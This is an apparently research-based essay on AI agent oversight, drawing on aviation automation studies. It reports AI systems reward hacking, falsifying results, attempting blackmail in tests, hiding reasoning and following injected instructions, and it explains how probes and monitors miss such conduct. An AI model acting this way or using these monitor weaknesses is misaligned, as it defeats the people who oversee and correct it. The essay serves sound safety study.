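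The developer could check the vault more carefully and train on harder cases, so that people are wrong in fewer situations, but this would not help with tampering that no available check can detect. Preferring the simpler reporter might not help either. If the system's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated than predicting what a person would believe. ARC was concerned that developers had no method that would reliably produce the right reporter and no direct way to tell which one they had, though it did not claim that training would always produce the wrong one.

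OpenAI researchers tried a more limited form of honesty training in 2025. After GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, it wrote a separate "confession" stating whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests that included reward hacking and scheming, the confessions often disclosed misconduct that the original answers had left out, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

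These confessions can be useful even when incomplete, because they may reveal misconduct that a busy reviewer would miss. But a grader has to decide whether each confession is honest. If the grader cannot detect some kind of misconduct, a confession that omits it will score as well as a complete one. The training therefore gives the strongest assurance about violations that people could in principle have found themselves.

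Training a model on what it would say can also affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when no one interrupted it. When they suppressed the internal representations that the training had added, most of the improvement disappeared. The reports and the behaviour therefore drew on the same representations, which is encouraging for self-reports in general. However, they trained the model towards known principles, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would report an objective its developers had not thought of.

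### Probes and readable internal patterns

The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of a model's activations and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested such probes on recorded runs of Gemini agents under pressure. It replayed the recordings through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations at layer 27, so it did not need Gemini's own activations.

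The probe for falsification scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one 97.9% of the time, but an alarm also needs a threshold. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 2% of neutral turns in the conversations, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, caught 35.9% at the 2% rate.

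The probe read a second model's activations rather than those of the agent that produced the run, so it could detect falsification only if the recording contained some trace of it. A customer without access to an agent's weights could use this approach, but it would miss a Gemini agent that concealed an objective without leaving evidence in the text. Reading the agent's own activations would remove that limitation, but would still require labelled examples. If a deception fools the people or models labelling those examples and they mark it as honest, a probe can learn the same mistake as ARC's reporter.

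Gurnee and colleagues developed a technique that does not need examples of deception. Their "Jacobian lens" finds the internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. A language model represents each position in a text as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Write *h*(*l*, *t*) for the numbers at layer *l* and position *t*. For each layer, the researchers computed

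*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*).

The derivative measures how a small change at position *t* would affect the final layer at the same position or a later one, *t*′. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts removes effects peculiar to one prompt. To read a new activation, the lens multiplies it by *J*(*l*) and then applies the model's usual step for turning its final layer into word scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say.

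The lens gave informative readings in tests of production models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "realistic" appeared as the model wrote its decision to edit the file, and "manipulation" was among the top words as it entered the false values. In another test, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared when its plan changed, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything about deception.

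The researchers also tried the lens on models in which other researchers had planted objectives. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward system, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for this model even when the prompt was a multiplication problem, but never for a comparison model without the planted objective.

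This comes closer to an FMA for an unknown objective than a probe does, since nobody had to build a detector for that objective. But "reward" and "bias" appeared in a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and the researchers already knew which ones mattered. Someone who did not know the objective would have to pick out those two words and then work out what they meant. The lens also works with single vocabulary items, so it may not give a clear reading for an objective that takes a sentence to describe.

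A reading can also show that a model's training was unusual without showing how far its cheating has developed. Another experiment used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare successive versions of the reward-hacking model from Anthropic's 2025 study. Words such as "fraud" and "secretly" appeared for the versions with the altered training and almost never for the baseline. However, they already appeared for a version trained only on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Prompts unrelated to coding produced no signal in any version, so an auditor would also have had to test the right kind of task.

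A model may be able to misbehave without producing a readable signal. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude evidently could use information about the language in another way when doing a well-practised task. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misconduct might bypass the readable patterns in the same way. A clean reading from the lens is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than a suspicious reading is of misconduct.

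### Evaluation awareness

Recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour much as a mode does, even though developers do not program a mode for being tested. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readings early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

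The researchers ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of the runs it described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning. They then suppressed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, such as "simulation" and "benchmark". With these suppressed, the model mentioned a test in 3% of the runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180, or about 7%.

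A developer who had seen only the 180 clean runs could have been 95% confident, if the runs were independent, that the blackmail rate in those conditions was below about 1.7%. That would have been correct for a model that recognised the test, but when the researchers suppressed this recognition, the rate was about four times that bound.

The experiment does not show that the model would commit blackmail in 7% of real cases. Suppressing words such as "fake" and "experiment" may have interfered with other reasoning, and the model in real use is unaltered. Even after the change, it refused in the large majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

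Evaluation awareness is also less distinct than an autopilot mode. No variable switches it on, there is no list of conditions that trigger it, and it may be present to different degrees. An indicator could still help testers, who could give less weight to good behaviour in any run where words related to testing appear. The absence of those words would be less informative, because the researchers compiled their list from readings of the same six prompts, and a different scenario might produce words that aren't on it.

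### Alarms about rare misconduct

Even a detector much better than the probes in *AgentDecept* would produce mostly false alarms if misconduct were rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 session in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of the bad sessions but raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 106 would be real.

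The same calculation gives worse results with the rates that *AgentDecept* measured for falsification.

| Detector | Real alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 56.8% detection, 2% false alarms | 57 | 19,998 | 1 in 353 |
| 18.9% detection, 1% false alarms | 19 | 9,999 | 1 in 530 |

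The stricter threshold makes each alarm less trustworthy, because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the real ones. People usually make a detector stricter for the opposite effect. The table also makes the probe look better than it would in use, because its false-alarm rates apply to single turns. If errors were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-turn sessions. In practice the errors would probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that figure.

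Pilots miss many FMA changes even though they rarely have reason to doubt the display. A supervisor who has checked a hundred alarms and found nothing has good reason to ignore the next one. Reviewing all 10,094 alarms from the better detector at five minutes each would also take about 840 hours, and would uncover 95 bad sessions.

Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display interrupt people only as forcefully as the danger justifies, allowing for the harm misleading interruptions do. By that standard, a detector with these error rates should probably mark sessions for later review rather than stop work each time, unless a missed case would be catastrophic. Sarter describes alarms that help busy operators decide whether to respond by indicating whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. If this detector had an accurate alarm of that kind, the alarm would nearly always show "possible",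 even though the detector catches 95% of bad sessions.

A detector that catches 95% of bad sessions would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,500 sessions for half of its alarms to be real. Adding a second detector could achieve nearly the same result. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 47% of the sessions that set off both would be bad. But two probes that read the same activations are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The second detector would add more if it used a different kind of evidence, such as an outside record of which files the agent changed.

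## Showing what the system is doing and will do next

Nine of the twenty 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study looked at a mode label and did not act on it. An alternative to mode labels is to show pilots what the aircraft is doing and where it is going. This might also suit AI agents better, because an observer can record what an agent does without having a name for the state that produced it.

### Silent corrections

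In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, in print 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that poor feedback was at fault in accidents that critics blamed on too much automation. One of his cases was a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady by correcting more and more, until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

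In another case, an aircraft was losing fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot quietly compensated for the imbalance. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was falling although he was feeding the engines from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and only then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right.

Norman asked what would have happened if the captains had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. A first officer would probably have remarked that he was having to correct more and more, and wondered why. In Norman's third case, which involved no automation, he saw a silent colleague causing the same trouble as a silent machine. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, and the first officer failed to notice because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway.

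In all three cases the crew could in principle have seen what was wrong. The autopilot moved the real control wheel, in full view of the pilots. When Norman later took part in an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. More alarms would not have been a good solution, since each alarm goes off at a single threshold and crews already had too many unreliable ones. Norman wanted the automation to give continual, unobtrusive comments like those crew members give each other. He thought that any competent programmer could write a warning for a particular fault, but that nobody knew how to do this for faults in general.

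A language model can now produce a running commentary on almost anything it does, but if an AI agent has a concealed objective, people may not be able to believe its commentary as a captain can believe Norman's imagined first officer. The first clue to the fuel leak came from a gauge, which did not depend on the autopilot to report its own actions.

### Naming the behaviour

Pilots often have to combine mode labels from several fields to work out the aircraft's behaviour. On a Boeing 777, for example, a pilot may have to read the autothrottle mode, the pitch mode and the autopilot's status to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998) tried to spare pilots of another airliner, the MD-11, from having to combine the fields themselves.

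In a survey of 203 MD-11 pilots at Federal Express, only 59% said they always or usually used the flight mode annunciator (FMA) to follow the vertical guidance, while 98% used the speed display and 94% the altitude display to see what the automation was commanding. The software used 289 rules to choose its targets and control modes, but no cockpit display named the manoeuvre that these choices served. The FMA showed the same pair of labels, PITCH and IDLE, for more than three different behaviours. The redesigned FMA gave each behaviour its own name.

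| Situation | What the automation does | Existing FMA | Redesigned FMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has had to stay high beyond its planned descent path | Descends at a higher speed to get back to the path quickly | 355 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 355, LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| The planned path turns out to be too steep | Holds its speed and waits for the path to become shallower | 340 PITCH, IDLE 14000 | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

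On the existing display, the two situations differ only in the target speed. A pilot who reads LATE DESCENT can also work out that the aircraft is more likely to miss an altitude restriction further on.

Feary and colleagues tested the new display in a simulator with 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. The first group flew with the existing FMA and no preparation. The second took a computer course on vertical guidance the night before, and the third took the course and flew with the new FMA. The experimenters stopped each flight at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. Pilots also used a set of sliding rules to construct the FMA reading they expected next.

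| Share of correct answers | Existing FMA | Existing FMA and course | New FMA and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present behaviour of the aircraft | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| All questions about the present situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| All questions about the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Constructing the next FMA reading | 79% | 86% | 91% |

The pilots with the new display had the least experience on the MD-11, averaging 604 hours against 1,672 for the group without the course, so greater familiarity with the aircraft probably doesn't explain the result. But no group had the new display without the course, so the experiment can't show what the display would do alone. The display group did significantly better than the course-only group at constructing the next reading, but its task was easier because it had to choose one label where the others chose two. The answer sheets also used the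 new names, so the other pilots had to translate. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The researchers derived the new labels from an exact description of the software, and nobody has such a description of an AI agent's objective. A display could still label the agent's actions, for example by showing that it is editing test files, but the operator would have to work out why it was doing so.

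### Displays that look ahead

Much of the trouble with cockpit automation involves climbs and descents. *Impact of vertical situation information on vertical mode awareness* (Vakil, Hansman and Midkiff, 1995) identified vertical guidance as needing better feedback and drew up requirements for an electronic display of the vertical situation. *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (2020) describes a later NASA simulator study of a path display called "Automation Does What?"

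Few such ideas have reached the cockpit. In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), Mumaw argued that several redesigns had reduced pilots' confusion, but that the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces. He blamed the cost of retraining pilots and certifying a changed cockpit. His "plan B" is an interpreter display, an extra screen that an airline could add to an existing aircraft. It would show in simple graphics what the autoflight system is doing and will do next, without changing the system itself.

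The software behind an interpreter display can calculate an airliner's future path from the active mode, the targets and the physics of flight. The developer of an AI agent has no comparable rules for predicting the agent's next choice. The developer could ask the agent for its plan, but would then have to trust the agent to report it accurately. Running many copies of the agent on the same task would give a rough forecast, if the copies behave in a trial as the agent does in real use. The consequences of a single proposed action are easier to predict. If an agent asks to delete a folder, ordinary software can list the folder's contents without predicting anything about the agent.

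David Woods, who helped to coin the term "automation surprise", has proposed a display for several software agents working at once. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025), a set of slides, describes a "What's Next" diagram that tracks what each agent will do next, given the other events under way, so that people can keep pace. Woods has custom examples of these diagrams but no tools for producing them at scale. He also summarises a new analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, which found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, or push the aircraft into an unusual state by compensating for it. This is the silent correction Norman described, but with more machines involved, and a diagram that covered each agent separately would not show it.

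### Instruments and accounts

An altimeter provides an outside measurement. It works from air pressure, so it reads correctly even when the autopilot is faulty. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) is strictly a self-report, though engineers have wired it to be accurate. An AI agent's summary of its work, its plan and its written reasoning are also self-reports, but they have no such wiring to make them accurate.

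An agent that works on a computer can be measured from outside in several ways. The software that carries out its commands can log them. Comparing files before and after the work shows what the agent added, changed or removed. A network record shows which other computers it contacted and how much data it sent. The recording equipment has to be beyond the agent's control and cover every route by which the agent can act.

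An operator can use these records without knowing the agent's objective by comparing them with, for example, the restrictions the user stated or the files that should still exist. If payroll files are missing, the file difference shows the loss, whether the agent deleted them by mistake, on a stranger's instructions or because deleting them was its objective.

Each recorded step may look harmless even when the steps together do damage, and the damage may come long after the agent has finished. An agent can also produce far more records than anyone will read. Two experiments in 2026 tested displays meant to address some of these problems.

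### Showing the consequence of an action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why a permission prompt that shows only the next step is insufficient. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request seems fine because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

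The alternative display shows the user's original restriction, word for word, next to the exact action awaiting approval. A sentence above the buttons states the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The display does not call the action a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the effect with the restriction.

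The sentence comes from a monitor that records the agent's commands and their effects and ignores the agent's own description of them. It keeps a list of ancestors for every file. Write *L*(*z*) for the ancestors of file *z*. When the agent writes a new file *z*′ using files *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the monitor applies the rule

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*).

The new file therefore inherits every ancestor of every file that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This cautious rule keeps the monitor from losing track of sensitive data when the agent moves it through several files. If part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

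Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
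| Details, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

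The sentences that these volunteers read were always correct. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless cases. If reviewers rejected 75.8% of the violations that the monitor found, as the volunteers did, and none of the ones it missed, about 32% of all violations would get through (1 − 0.892 × 0.758), nearly the same as for people reading the full log. This estimate is pessimistic, because some reviewers would notice a violation without help, but errors in the monitor could easily cancel the benefit of a clearer display. Hossain and colleagues next want to test whether a confident but wrong sentence makes reviewers less careful.

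The monitor performs much worse when records are incomplete. It found 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 after the researchers removed part of the data. The agents in this test were small models following an attacker's instructions, and none had an unintended objective of its own. The monitor would handle an agent with such an objective in the same way, because its method doesn't depend on why an agent acts. But an agent that chose its own steps might produce chains unlike those in the test.

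Careful review also takes longer, at 33.2 seconds per approval, or about 55 minutes for a hundred, compared with 27 minutes for the short prompt. Real users would also see violations in far fewer than half of their requests, and people who nearly always press "approve" tend to stop reading.

### Reviewing finished work

Many users look at an agent's result when it has finished instead of checking each step. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well 20 regular users of AI agents could judge whether an agent had succeeded at office tasks after watching recordings of its work. In some sessions, participants had a chat window with the output and a list of completed steps. In others, they could also open a graph of the steps showing each step's inputs and outputs.

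Participants judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The graph helped most when the error changed the shape of the process. In one task, the agent failed to list non-fiction books in a third spreadsheet, and a participant noticed that the graph had two branches instead of three. The graph helped less when the steps looked right but the content was wrong, as when an agent accepted a job applicant after wrongly placing the applicant's fictional home town in Europe.

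Every recording contained an error, so someone who distrusted all of the agent's work would have scored 100%. The study therefore measures how often people notice faults but not how often they raise false alarms. A language model built the graph from the recorded actions, so a missing branch could in principle be a mistake in the graph, although Wu and colleagues had checked the graphs for these particular tasks.

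How participants used the evidence seems to have mattered as much as having it. Those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the finished spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, while those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the study doesn't show that telling everyone to do so would have the same effect. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the job was done. Another didn't check the final sheet because it was too long.

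In the hardest task, the agent had to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews and then added everything anyway. Nobody without the graph noticed, and only two of the six participants with the graph saw that no line connected the reading step to the writing step. The evidence was visible on the screen, just as the turned control wheel was visible in Norman's fuel leak example.

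### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can read it. This text is the closest equivalent to the remarks of Norman's first officer. It may reveal an action before the agent takes it, and it may also include the reason for the action, which a file diff cannot show.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and a large group of co-authors from competing AI companies and other institutions gave two reasons to expect this text to be informative. On a hard enough task, a model has to use the text as working memory, so the important steps must appear in it. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. They called the opportunity to monitor this text fragile, because further training might make it less readable and future designs might reason without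 producing text. They urged developers to measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, and to consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

Researchers at Anthropic had already found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In a 2025 study, they gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers at first made models more likely to disclose what had influenced them, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

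This result casts less doubt on written reasoning about complicated plans, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took work to use, and found that the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. So the text seems most reliable on tasks that a model can't do without it, as Korbak and colleagues expected. But a harmful action can be very simple, so a model may be able to take it without writing out its reasoning.

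A developer can also damage this evidence by trying to improve it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The value of the evidence can also change between models. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who had learned to rely on earlier models' reasoning would have to reassess how far to trust reasoning that shows no sign of misbehaviour.

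If an agent openly states a plan to break a rule, that is good reason to stop it and investigate. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that it will follow the rule, especially if breaking the rule takes only one step.

### An agent that deletes the backups

Suppose a company's 1,000 GB server disk is 95% full, and an employee tells an agent to free some space. The agent deletes a 240 GB folder called "archive", which held every backup of the customer database. The table shows what different kinds of evidence might contain.

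| Evidence | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "Removed 240 GB of old files" | That the files were backups |
| Disk gauge | Usage down from 95% to 71% | What the agent deleted |
| Action log | One command that deletes "archive" | What the folder held |
| File difference | The names of 1,800 deleted files | Which of them anyone needed |
| Consequence display | "This deletes every recorded backup of the customer database" | Copies that the recorder doesn't know about |
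| Written reasoning | Perhaps why the agent chose this folder | Anything the agent did not write down |

The summary and the disk gauge reading are both true. The gauge is an outside measurement that the agent can't falsify, but it measures only what the employee asked for. An employee who checked it would think the job had gone well, and might not learn otherwise until the database failed weeks later. An independent instrument is useful here only if it covers something the company doesn't want to lose.

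The action log and the file difference both record the loss, but the employee has to recognise it. A list of 1,800 file names is easy to skip, as the participant with the long spreadsheet did. The consequence display shows the loss in one sentence and can do so before the deletion. To produce that sentence, the monitor has to identify the backup files, which it could do from the backup program's records.

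The employee never said to keep the backups, so a monitor has no restriction to enforce. When Hossain and colleagues ran their monitor without the user's restrictions, it found only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A person who reads that the deletion will remove every backup can immediately supply the missing restriction, which is a good reason to show people the consequence even when software can detect it.

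Suppose the agent instead changes a setting so that the backup program keeps files for one day instead of thirty. A file difference taken when the agent finishes would show one changed number and no deleted backups. That night, the backup program would delete most of them. A display could warn of this only if it predicted the effect of the new setting. It could do this because people wrote the backup program's rules and an engineer can look them up.

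None of the outside records shows why the agent deleted the files. It may have mistaken them for rubbish, known what they were but cared only about freeing space, or wanted the company to lose them. Its written reasoning might help the employee tell which. If the agent wrote that the folder held backups but that deleting it would meet the target, the employee would learn something that no log could show. If it wrote that the files looked unused, the employee could compare this with the log, and the claim would be hard to believe if the agent had opened a file describing the backup schedule a minute earlier.

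The employee can refuse the deletion without knowing why the agent proposed it, because losing the backups is reason enough. Deciding whether to give the agent another job is harder, because an agent that misread a folder name needs a different response from one that was trying to delete the backups.

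## Training operators without a correct manual

The employee decides whether to give the agent another job based on their beliefs about the agent, which people mostly form through training and experience.

Part of airline training explains how the automation works, such as what the autopilot does if a pilot pushes against it in go-around mode. Another part builds habits that are useful whatever the automation does. Pilots learn to check one instrument against another, call out mode changes, state what they expect before they act, and switch to simpler automation when something surprises them. Instructors can explain a system correctly only if somebody knows how it works, which is a problem when an AI agent's objective is unknown. Teaching the habits requires less knowledge of the system.

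### How well pilots understand the automation

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which a properly working system had surprised its crew. They could use 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot saw three of the five events below and could offer as many explanations as they liked. The last column gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

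| Event | Cause | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle to turn in time | 83% |
| Pilot enters an altitude below the aircraft during a climb, and the aircraft keeps climbing | Altitude capture had already begun | 49% |
| Aircraft ignores a command to turn just after takeoff | The autopilot holds the takeoff track up to a certain height | 48% |
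| Aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the flight plan, so the computer kept the last heading | 29% |
| Aircraft misses an altitude restriction in a programmed descent | The result depends on calculations that the pilot cannot see | 21% |

Pilots were best at explaining why the aircraft overshot the radio beam, probably because an aircraft flown by hand would overshoot it for the same reason. They did worst when the answer depended on data inside the flight management computer. The second event is what happened to the crew that climbed to 28,500 feet, and about half the pilots could not fully explain it even with time to think.

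The captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418, and the captains rated the flight management system as more predictable and easier to understand. Yet the quality of pilots' explanations was not related to their rank, flight hours or source of automation training. Pilots who considered the system more predictable did explain the events better, but their understanding may have come first, since a pilot who understands a system will naturally find it easier to predict. The result is therefore not a reason for airlines to tell pilots that the system is predictable.

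Mauro and colleagues concluded that existing training did not reliably produce a deep understanding. They wanted pilots to learn four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. The developer of an AI agent can list the tools it controls and the files it can read, but nobody knows what target it pursues.

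### Where the correct explanation comes from

To grade those answers, Mauro and colleagues had to know what the automation does. The software is the best source for that, and the manuals pilots study may not describe it accurately. In *Evaluating flight crew operator manual documentation*, Sherry and Feary (1998) compared a crew manual's description of one autopilot mode, for vertical speed and flight path angle, with the behaviour defined in the autopilot's software. From this comparison, they argued that the software's requirements should also determine what pilots learn. In a thesis, Vakil proposed that designers write a model of the automation early and base both the software specification and the training on it.

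Sherry, Feary and colleagues built a course this way in *Autopilot Tutor*. The tutor is a web page with a working copy of the autopilot's control panel and display. It gives the pilot an air traffic control instruction, and the pilot must choose the right control and predict the resulting mode label. Each control carries an extra label that changes with the situation. For example, the label on the vertical speed wheel would warn that turning the wheel during altitude capture takes the aircraft away from the selected altitude, the behavior that surprised the MD-88 captain. The tutor also draws the region in which capture will begin. It gradually removes these aids as the pilot improves, because the real cockpit does not have them.

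Because every drill came from a model of the actual software, Sherry and colleagues could guarantee that the training was accurate, even for rare combinations of events. They had not yet tested whether pilots learned more from the drills than from their manuals.

Rushby's proposal to check training material formally depends on the same kind of reference. Someone could build a similar tutor for a coding agent's permission settings, but the closest thing to a manual for the model inside the agent is the company's description of its intended objective. An operator who learned that description would be well prepared for the system the company meant to build, which may differ from the one it built. Similarly, the Nagoya captain may have been well prepared for a 747, but he was flying an Airbus A300.

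### Habits that work without an explanation

A pilot cleared to 5,000 feet can say "levelling at 5,000" and watch the altimeter without knowing how altitude capture works. This habit requires only a definite expectation and an instrument that would show if it is wrong.

According to Avi-Go, an aviation website, an FAA advisory circular tells pilots to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is on, anticipating each manoeuvre before it happens. It also advises them to check the flight mode annunciator (FMA) whenever they change something on the autopilot's control panel. That check catches a command that had the wrong effect, but it would miss a mode change that the automation made by itself.

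Crews often notice automation surprises late. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 surprises reported by US airline crews in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Controllers spotted 63% of course deviations before the pilots did. Crews file these reports voluntarily, so the percentages may not represent surprises in general, but they suggest that an outside observer is often a better check than the crew's own attention.

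The reports also describe crews dropping to simpler automation. In 72 cases, the aircraft was following a programmed vertical path when the surprise came. Crews went back to the same automation in 32% of these cases, entered simpler commands on the control panel in 22%, and flew by hand in 42%. Trippe and Mauro concluded that crews can recover without flying by hand. They did not compare how well the responses worked.

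Airlines do not yet know how best to teach monitoring. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues put 19 first officers in a 737 simulator with a captain who was secretly part of the research team. The captain made deliberate mistakes for the first officers to catch, such as asking for the wing flaps at too high a speed. Halfway through, the first officers received an hour of training in how to keep asking themselves what the aircraft was doing.

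The first officers who caught a mistake seemed to look more at whichever display mattered for that problem, while the others spread their attention in much the same way each time. The researchers did not test this pattern statistically, and some of the groups were very small. If the pattern is real, teaching a fixed scan of the instruments would not be enough. After the training, their initial analysis found no change in where pilots looked, though the training had not tried to change that.

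An operator can use the same habits with an AI agent. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Before the agent starts, the developer writes down the two files it should need to change. Afterwards, the diff shows that the agent also changed a third file, in the settings that control which tests run. The developer can stop and investigate without any theory of what the agent is after. Without the written list, the developer might have found a reason to accept the third change.

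If the agent instead writes the expected test answers into the date-reading file, it changes only a file on the list, so nothing contradicts the developer's expectation. To catch this, the developer would need a different prediction, such as that the program will correctly read ten dates that are not in the tests. When the objective is unknown, habits help only to the extent that the operator predicts things that a good and a bad agent would do differently.

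### What users learn about AI systems

Explaining more about an AI system might even make people less careful with it, although the evidence comes from one small experiment. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a job application letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also covered how it worked. When a participant asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions, and the researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five.

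People who had seen the longer video scored higher on a quiz about the assistant. But they accepted more of its faulty suggestions, and their finished letters contained more errors for their length, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that understanding the assistant may have led people to trust it too much.

There are reasons to doubt this. A pilot study with eight people found the opposite. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had the explanation and in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who did not. In the main experiment, 42% of the group with the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but the imbalance could still have affected the letters.

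The explanation may also have been poorly suited to this task. The longer video explained how a language model generated the suggestions and how the system filtered them, but it did not cover the extra step that inserted the mistakes. Participants could therefore have a correct account of most of the system but lack the part they needed to supervise it. Anyone who teaches operators about an AI agent's tools and training but can't tell them its objective risks the same result.

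Long experience with an AI system can also leave an operator with a wrong model of it. A developer who had watched GPT-5 only on the short problems in *ImpossibleBench* might reasonably have concluded that it seldom takes shortcuts, although it took them on most of the tasks from real software projects. More practice with short problems would have made the developer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

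Rismani and colleagues point out that retraining an AI system also makes it hard to say what a correct mental model of it would be. An airline retrains pilots when they move to a different aircraft, but a company can replace the model behind a product without changing its interface. Instructors can still teach what people have observed an AI system do, as long as they give the model version and kind of task for each observation.

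### The auditing game

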